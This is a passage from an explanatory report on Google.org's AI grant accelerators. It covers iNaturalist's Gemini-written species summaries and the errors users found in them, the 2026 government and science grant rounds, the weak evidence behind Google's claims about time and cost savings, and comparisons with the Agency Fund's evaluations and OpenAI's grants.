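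iNaturalist's executive director, Scott Loarie, apologized for the poor communication. Loarie wrote in *What is this* that grants and credits from technology companies had helped keep the site online and noncommercial for almost 18 years, and that Google would get nothing in return except "some of the glow." iNaturalist also said that Google would have no special access to users' data. On 11 June it promised to drop the demo if it proved unhelpful, damaged data quality, had outsized environmental impacts or was too flawed in other ways.

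The promise about data means only that Google gets no more of it than anyone else. Much of what users post is already public under licenses that allow noncommercial reuse, so Google could see it before the grant and still can.

The replies left it unclear whether iNaturalist still meant to use generative AI. Loarie had written that the demo would probably use a large language model in some way and that iNaturalist was considering letting users opt out, but one of Myers's readers believed that the developers had ruled out generative AI. Myers suspected that the money had come before the reason for using AI. The accelerator's rules give this some support, since a plan for user-written pages without generative AI could hardly have won the grant.

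### What became of the demo

iNaturalist met its deadline. On 3 December 2025, iNaturalist (2025) released ID Summaries, a demo with identification tips for about 150 species. It used only remarks by 28 experienced identifiers who had volunteered and four members of staff. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the summaries, and iNaturalist published estimates of the energy, carbon and water this took.

The 32 contributors had written 1,269,580 remarks and comments, an average of almost 40,000 each. Because so few people held so much of the site's expertise, iNaturalist had good reason to worry about losing even a few of its most active identifiers.

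iNaturalist discarded most of this text before Gemini summarized any of it. It removed very short remarks and those on observations that users had not identified to species or subspecies level, which left 182,287. It then kept only species with at least 50 remarks from at least three people. That left 44,049 remarks on 173 species, about 3% of the original number, and iNaturalist chose the top 150 species. The thresholds guard against relying on one person's opinion, but they also exclude obscure groups with few experts, such as some midges, where beginners may need the most help.

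Each summary links to the remarks it is based on. Users can vote on both the summaries and the remarks, and iNaturalist planned to use the votes in later versions. The demo is separate from the main site, so an error in a summary doesn't appear beside anyone's observations.

Identifiers soon found mistakes. In *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist’s Community Expertise*, the forum thread about the demo, a staff member described voting down a summary based mostly on their own remarks. It listed a red head as an identifying feature of the common garter snake, which works in coastal California but not across the rest of the snake's range. Another summary treated a rattle as a sign of one species of rattlesnake, though every rattlesnake has one. An expert on spurges, a group of flowering plants, found that Gemini had picked the right features and ranked them correctly by importance but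 sounded too sure of them.

A user who tried to learn a species of ladybird from the demo ran into a related problem. The summary recommended looking for two converging lines behind the head, and the user began confirming other people's observations on that basis, then discovered that at least one close relative can have the same lines. The original remarks behind the summary had compared the ladybird with a different group, which lacks those lines.

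In all these cases, Gemini got much of the information right but lost the context. People usually write a remark to settle a particular question, such as which of two species is in a photograph from a particular place. The answer can be true in that case but misleading as a general rule. One user in the *Exploring New Ways* thread thought that more contributors and better prompts would solve part of the problem, but doubted whether a model could, like the human author of a field guide, build a complete guide from remarks that each compare only a few species.

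Many users preferred the collected remarks to the summaries, and several in the same thread asked iNaturalist to show only the originals. The best argument for summaries came from a user in *What is this*, who imagined more than a thousand notes saying, in different words and languages, that a certain flower is hairy. Nobody would want to read them all. A model could remove the repetition and still quote the best remarks word for word, which would avoid most of the errors that users found. Some identifiers also said the demo would encourage them to write better remarks, which would help readers whether or not iNaturalist kept the AI.

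The demo may never become part of the main site. A user who watched iNaturalist's Demo Day presentation concluded that it would not reach production, because the presentation moved quickly from a screenshot of the demo to a vision of a quite different future product. This is one user's interpretation, not an announcement. Similarly, iNaturalist never added an earlier AI demo, built under a Microsoft grant, to the site, but what it learned from that demo led it to release a photo similarity feature.

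## The 2026 accelerators for government and science, and how results are measured

In 2026 Google.org attached the accelerator to two of its themed grant competitions, called Impact Challenges, one on government services and one on science. It does not appear to have announced a third cohort under the Generative AI name. According to the *Impact Report 2025*, it had already run 46 Impact Challenges and given $310 million through them to more than 550 organizations.

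### Projects with governments

On 18 February, Google (2026) announced the first competition, AI for Government Innovation, with $30 million. It cited figures showing that 80% of public servants felt empowered by AI, but only 18% thought their governments used it effectively.

Google offered each recipient from $1 million to more than $3 million, to spend over 36 months, and up to $200,000 in cloud credits, according to the competition's FAQ, *Google.org Impact Challenge* (2026). The main new condition was a government partner, meaning a body that a national, state or local government has set up, owns or controls. Organizations could apply without one, but finalists had to provide proof of a partnership, such as a letter of support. Google also excluded projects that only improved internal office work and brought the public no measurable benefit.

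Having a government partner makes it less likely that a nonprofit will build a good tool that no agency adopts. But a letter of support is easy for an official to give, and it doesn't oblige the government to run the tool or pay for it later.

Google.org lists 15 recipient organizations in *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge*, with seven under economy, four under health and four under resilience. Clear Letter rewrites confusing government letters in plain language and lists the next steps. Code for America Labs is working with the US tax agency to speed up free tax filing for low-income households. In India, Froncort.AI guides health workers to clusters of tuberculosis, malaria and dengue that broad campaigns miss. Nagoya University's project maps the supply of and demand for emergency medical care during disasters.

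Most entries name a particular government or agency, but a few give only a type of agency. Johns Hopkins University's partners are listed as "municipal traffic departments," and Clear Letter's as state departments of health and human services. These organizations may well have given Google more detail privately.

Some of the tools could affect people who never chose to use them. TOJIL, for example, drafts case documents for the state prosecutor's office in Oaxaca, Mexico, to help clear a backlog. Prosecutors supervise the drafting, but they face the same temptation as Nava's caseworkers to approve a document because it looks complete. A mistake could harm a victim or a suspect.

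Google planned an in-person kickoff in September and a Demo Day in December, with officials in the audience. That schedule leaves about three months to build a prototype, although the same FAQ elsewhere lists six months. As of 5 December 2026, Google did not appear to have published an account of the Demo Day, which may not have happened yet.

### Projects in science

Google launched AI for Science on the same day, also with $30 million. On 14 October, *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs* (Johnson, 2026) announced $36 million for 17 organizations. A separate, earlier fund with a similar name gave $20 million to 12 recipients (Google, *We’re announcing the 12 recipients of our AI for Science fund*).

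The science competition changed the accelerator's purpose by asking for projects on a "critical, unresolved question" in health or the environment. Google had turned away research proposals in 2025 and did so again in the government competition. The science competition's FAQ, also titled *Google.org Impact Challenge* (2026), says that outside specialists would help review the finalists.

Nine of the 17 projects in the science list, *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge*, are about health. The Allen Institute, in the United States, will use an AI model to design DNA sequences that reach the brain cells most vulnerable to neurodegenerative disease. Laboratory tests of the sequences will help improve the next designs. The University of Cape Town is mapping variation in the genes that control how Africans' bodies process drugs, which could help doctors choose safer treatments.

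A project at the University of California, Berkeley, aims to interpret AI models for medical research. A model may predict disease from a heart trace without anyone knowing which features of the trace it relies on. The researchers want to identify those features and turn them into hypotheses that doctors can test.

The other eight projects come under "climate resilience," which Google interprets broadly. AfriClimate AI is trying to give people in the Sahel and East Africa earlier warning of flash floods. Two other projects work on stellarators, experimental fusion reactors that hold hot plasma in place with twisted magnetic fields. One of these, at the University of Texas at Austin, uses surrogate models, which are neural networks that learn to imitate a slow physics simulation. Designers can then try far more reactor shapes than the full simulation would allow. Even if this works, fusion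 is unlikely to improve climate resilience for many years.

Recipients do not have to join the accelerator to receive their grants, and joining brings no extra money. Google has not said how many of the 17 are taking part. The program lasts six months and was due to start in the fall, so those who joined should finish in spring 2027.

### Four rounds compared

| Round | Total | Recipients | Average grant | Main conditions |
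|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, 2024 | More than $20 million | 21 | About $0.95 million | Google.org chose without an open call |
| Generative AI, 2025 | $30 million | 20 | $1.5 million | Generative AI at the center of the project; six-month program |
| AI for Government Innovation, 2026 | $30 million | 15 | $2 million | Government partner; prototype for a December Demo Day |
| AI for Science, 2026 | $36 million | 17 | About $2.1 million | Unresolved scientific question; accelerator optional |

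The averages are totals divided by the number of recipients, not actual awards. Science applicants could request from $500,000 to more than $3 million, so some grants may be several times larger than others.

The average grant has more than doubled since 2024, but part of the latest increase is due to longer grant periods. Recipients in 2025 had 30 months to spend their money, compared with 36 months for those in 2026. Per month, the average rose from $50,000 to about $56,000 for government and $59,000 for science, increases of 11% and 18%.

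### Two-thirds of the time and half the cost

Google.org made its broadest claim about results in the *Impact Report 2025*, where it wrote that grantees report reaching their goals with AI in less than a third of the time, on average, and for half the money. Google (2025) repeated the claim when it released the report.

The report's single page on methodology lists the sources for all its figures, which are Google's administrative records, grantees' reports and other direct communication with grantees. The outcome data run from 2017 to the end of 2024. Google doesn't say how many grantees answered, what question they answered or what they compared AI with.

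The missing comparison is the most serious of these gaps. A nonprofit might reach its goal in one year for $500,000 and report that AI saved two years and another $500,000. The time and money it spent may come from its accounts, but the savings depend on its guess about a project that never happened. If the goal was to build an AI chatbot, it is hard to imagine a version without AI. Grantees also have a reason to give their funder good news, and those that closed, as Benefits Data Trust did, may not have answered.

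The claim is also older than the accelerator. In September 2022, *Our commitment on using AI to accelerate progress on global development goals* (Manyika, 2022) said Google believed its future grantees could halve either the time or the cost of achieving their goals. A year later, *Using data and AI to track progress toward the UN Global Goals* (Manyika, 2023) reported that grantees were achieving their goals both in a third of the time and at half the cost. Lewin used almost the same figures on the day the accelerator started, before its first cohort had any results. Google used them again when it announced grants for AI training at American nonprofits.

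The figures don't isolate the accelerator's results, because they cover many other grants and stop before the second cohort began. The savings may be real for some grantees, but the trade publication ESG News asked what evidence showed that AI had caused them, and the methodology page doesn't give any.

In the same report, organizations with Google.org Fellowship teams said they had cut the time to reach their goals by more than 60%. Some of these savings may be counted twice. Some Fellows worked on AI tools, so a grantee could credit the same saved months to AI in one answer and to Google's engineers in another.

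For the accelerator itself, the report gives only a forecast that the two cohorts will together reach 45 million people by 2028. If the first cohort's projection of 30 million still stands, the second would reach about 15 million, half as many people with 50% more money. The second cohort could still do as much good, since a tool for cancer patients may help each person more than a chatbot with millions of users does.

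Google was more open about its methods in *Putting AI to Work for Your Mission*, which reports that nonprofit staff who use AI save an average of 8.8 hours a week. Those savings are also self-reported, but Google disclosed the size of the survey and the firm that ran it.

### How the Agency Fund evaluates its tools

A smaller accelerator has put more emphasis on evaluation. The Agency Fund, which funds and advises nonprofits that work mostly in poorer countries, started it in January 2025 with OpenAI and the Center for Global Development, a think tank. According to the program's website, each organization gets $500,000 and up to $100,000 in OpenAI credits. The $500,000 is a third of Google.org's average for 2025. During the year-long program, the fund's engineers and behavioral scientists work inside the nonprofits' teams.

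According to the Agency Fund's *Agency Fund Accelerator*, an update on the first eight organizations, some teams score the model's answers and monitor live use on a dashboard. Others run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a tool and compare the results. The fund provides open-source software for these experiments, called Evidential, and a guide to evaluating AI.

Precision Development, for example, sends advice to coffee farmers in India. It is comparing messages written by a language model with messages written by people, to see which kind farmers respond to, understand and use better in the field. This is close to the comparison that Google.org's claim about time and cost lacks, because some farmers get the service without AI-written advice.

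In a randomized evaluation, Reach Digital Health used AI to personalize survey questions for mothers on MomConnect, South Africa's national maternal health messaging service. Fewer mothers answered the personalized survey than a fixed questionnaire sent by text message. However, the conversational format increased the number of messages mothers sent to the service by up to 42%, so counting only those messages would have made the new survey look like a success.

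Tests of the technology itself can also show how much work remains. Jacaranda Health, which was also in Google.org's first cohort, cut the rate of wrong words in its Swahili speech system from 89% to 15%. About one word in seven is still wrong, which could matter in a question about bleeding or a baby's breathing. Because two accelerators have supported Jacaranda, it is hard to credit its progress to either one.

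Some of the Agency Fund's evidence is weaker. The update reports that 70% of active users of FarmerChat, an advice tool for farmers, said they had adopted a practice it recommended. Farmers who found the advice useless had probably stopped using the tool, so they weren't counted, and some active users might have adopted the practice anyway.

The Agency Fund (2026) announced seven organizations for its second cohort, with a different list of funders. It had started the accelerator to find out whether generative AI can improve human welfare where people need it most, and admitted that "we haven’t quite answered that question yet."

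The average effect of a tool can also hide harm to some of its users. The Center for Global Development describes a randomized evaluation of an AI business coach in Kenya. Profits or revenue rose 15% for entrepreneurs who were already doing well but fell 10% for those who were struggling. A survey of satisfied users, or even a trial that measured only the average effect, could have missed the harm to struggling entrepreneurs.

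Google required applicants to both 2026 competitions to set measurable goals and justify their ideas with research, but neither FAQ requires a comparison group or an independent evaluation. Tabiya's trials of Compass show that a Google.org grantee can run such evaluations, though J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* describes completed studies of AI in social programs as "still scarce."

### Google's commercial interest

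Google sells the computing that these tools need, so the accelerator may bring it customers. Cloud credits pay for the early months, but the bills continue for as long as people use the tool. When the credits run out, moving to another company may mean rewriting software, testing a new model and retraining staff, so a nonprofit could find it easier to keep paying Google.

Google's own documents provide some evidence for this concern. One goal in the *Impact Report 2025* is to support nonprofits in "using Google's tools to amplify their social impact." The science FAQ warns that free help from Google's employees may be most relevant to projects that use Google Cloud. Successful grantees are also good advertising. NonProfit PRO's *Google Accepting Applications for Generative AI Accelerator Program* quotes the founder of Beyond 12, who credited Google Cloud with making it possible to serve millions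 of students.

Governments are much larger potential customers than most nonprofits. In the government FAQ, Google suggested several of its products to applicants, including Gemini Enterprise, a platform for AI agents, and a service that analyzes road data. EconoTimes' *Google Starts Private Preview of AI Service for Select U.S. Agencies* (2026) reports that Google began testing Gemini for government services in October with agencies including the US health department. The Demo Day would introduce officials to projects built with Google's help, though there is no evidence that Google designed the competition to sell the Gemini service.

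Google can reply that it told applicants to both competitions that they did not have to use its products, and that it generally requires recipients to release their work as open source. Nava's assistant mainly uses OpenAI's models, which suggests that Google also allowed other companies' products in 2025.

The first reply is stronger, though free credits and expert help still make Google the easiest choice. Open-source code gives a nonprofit the right to move its software, but not the staff or money to do it. The credits are a fairly small part of the package, since the maximum of $200,000 is a tenth of the average government grant. In the Agency Fund's accelerator, OpenAI's credits could be worth up to a fifth of the cash, so the same concern applies there.

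In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit side of OpenAI, gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. According to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the grants are unrestricted and recipients can use any AI product or none, so a legal aid office could try a tool, decide that it gives bad advice and spend the rest of the money on lawyers.

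OpenAI may still gain if more nonprofits become interested in AI, since it sells some of the best-known products. But a grantee can choose a competitor or give up on AI without abandoning a project it promised to build. Unrestricted grants are harder to evaluate, though. The 163 recipients range from a jazz workshop to local newspapers, and many are only beginning to explore what AI could do for them, so they have no common product or result to compare.
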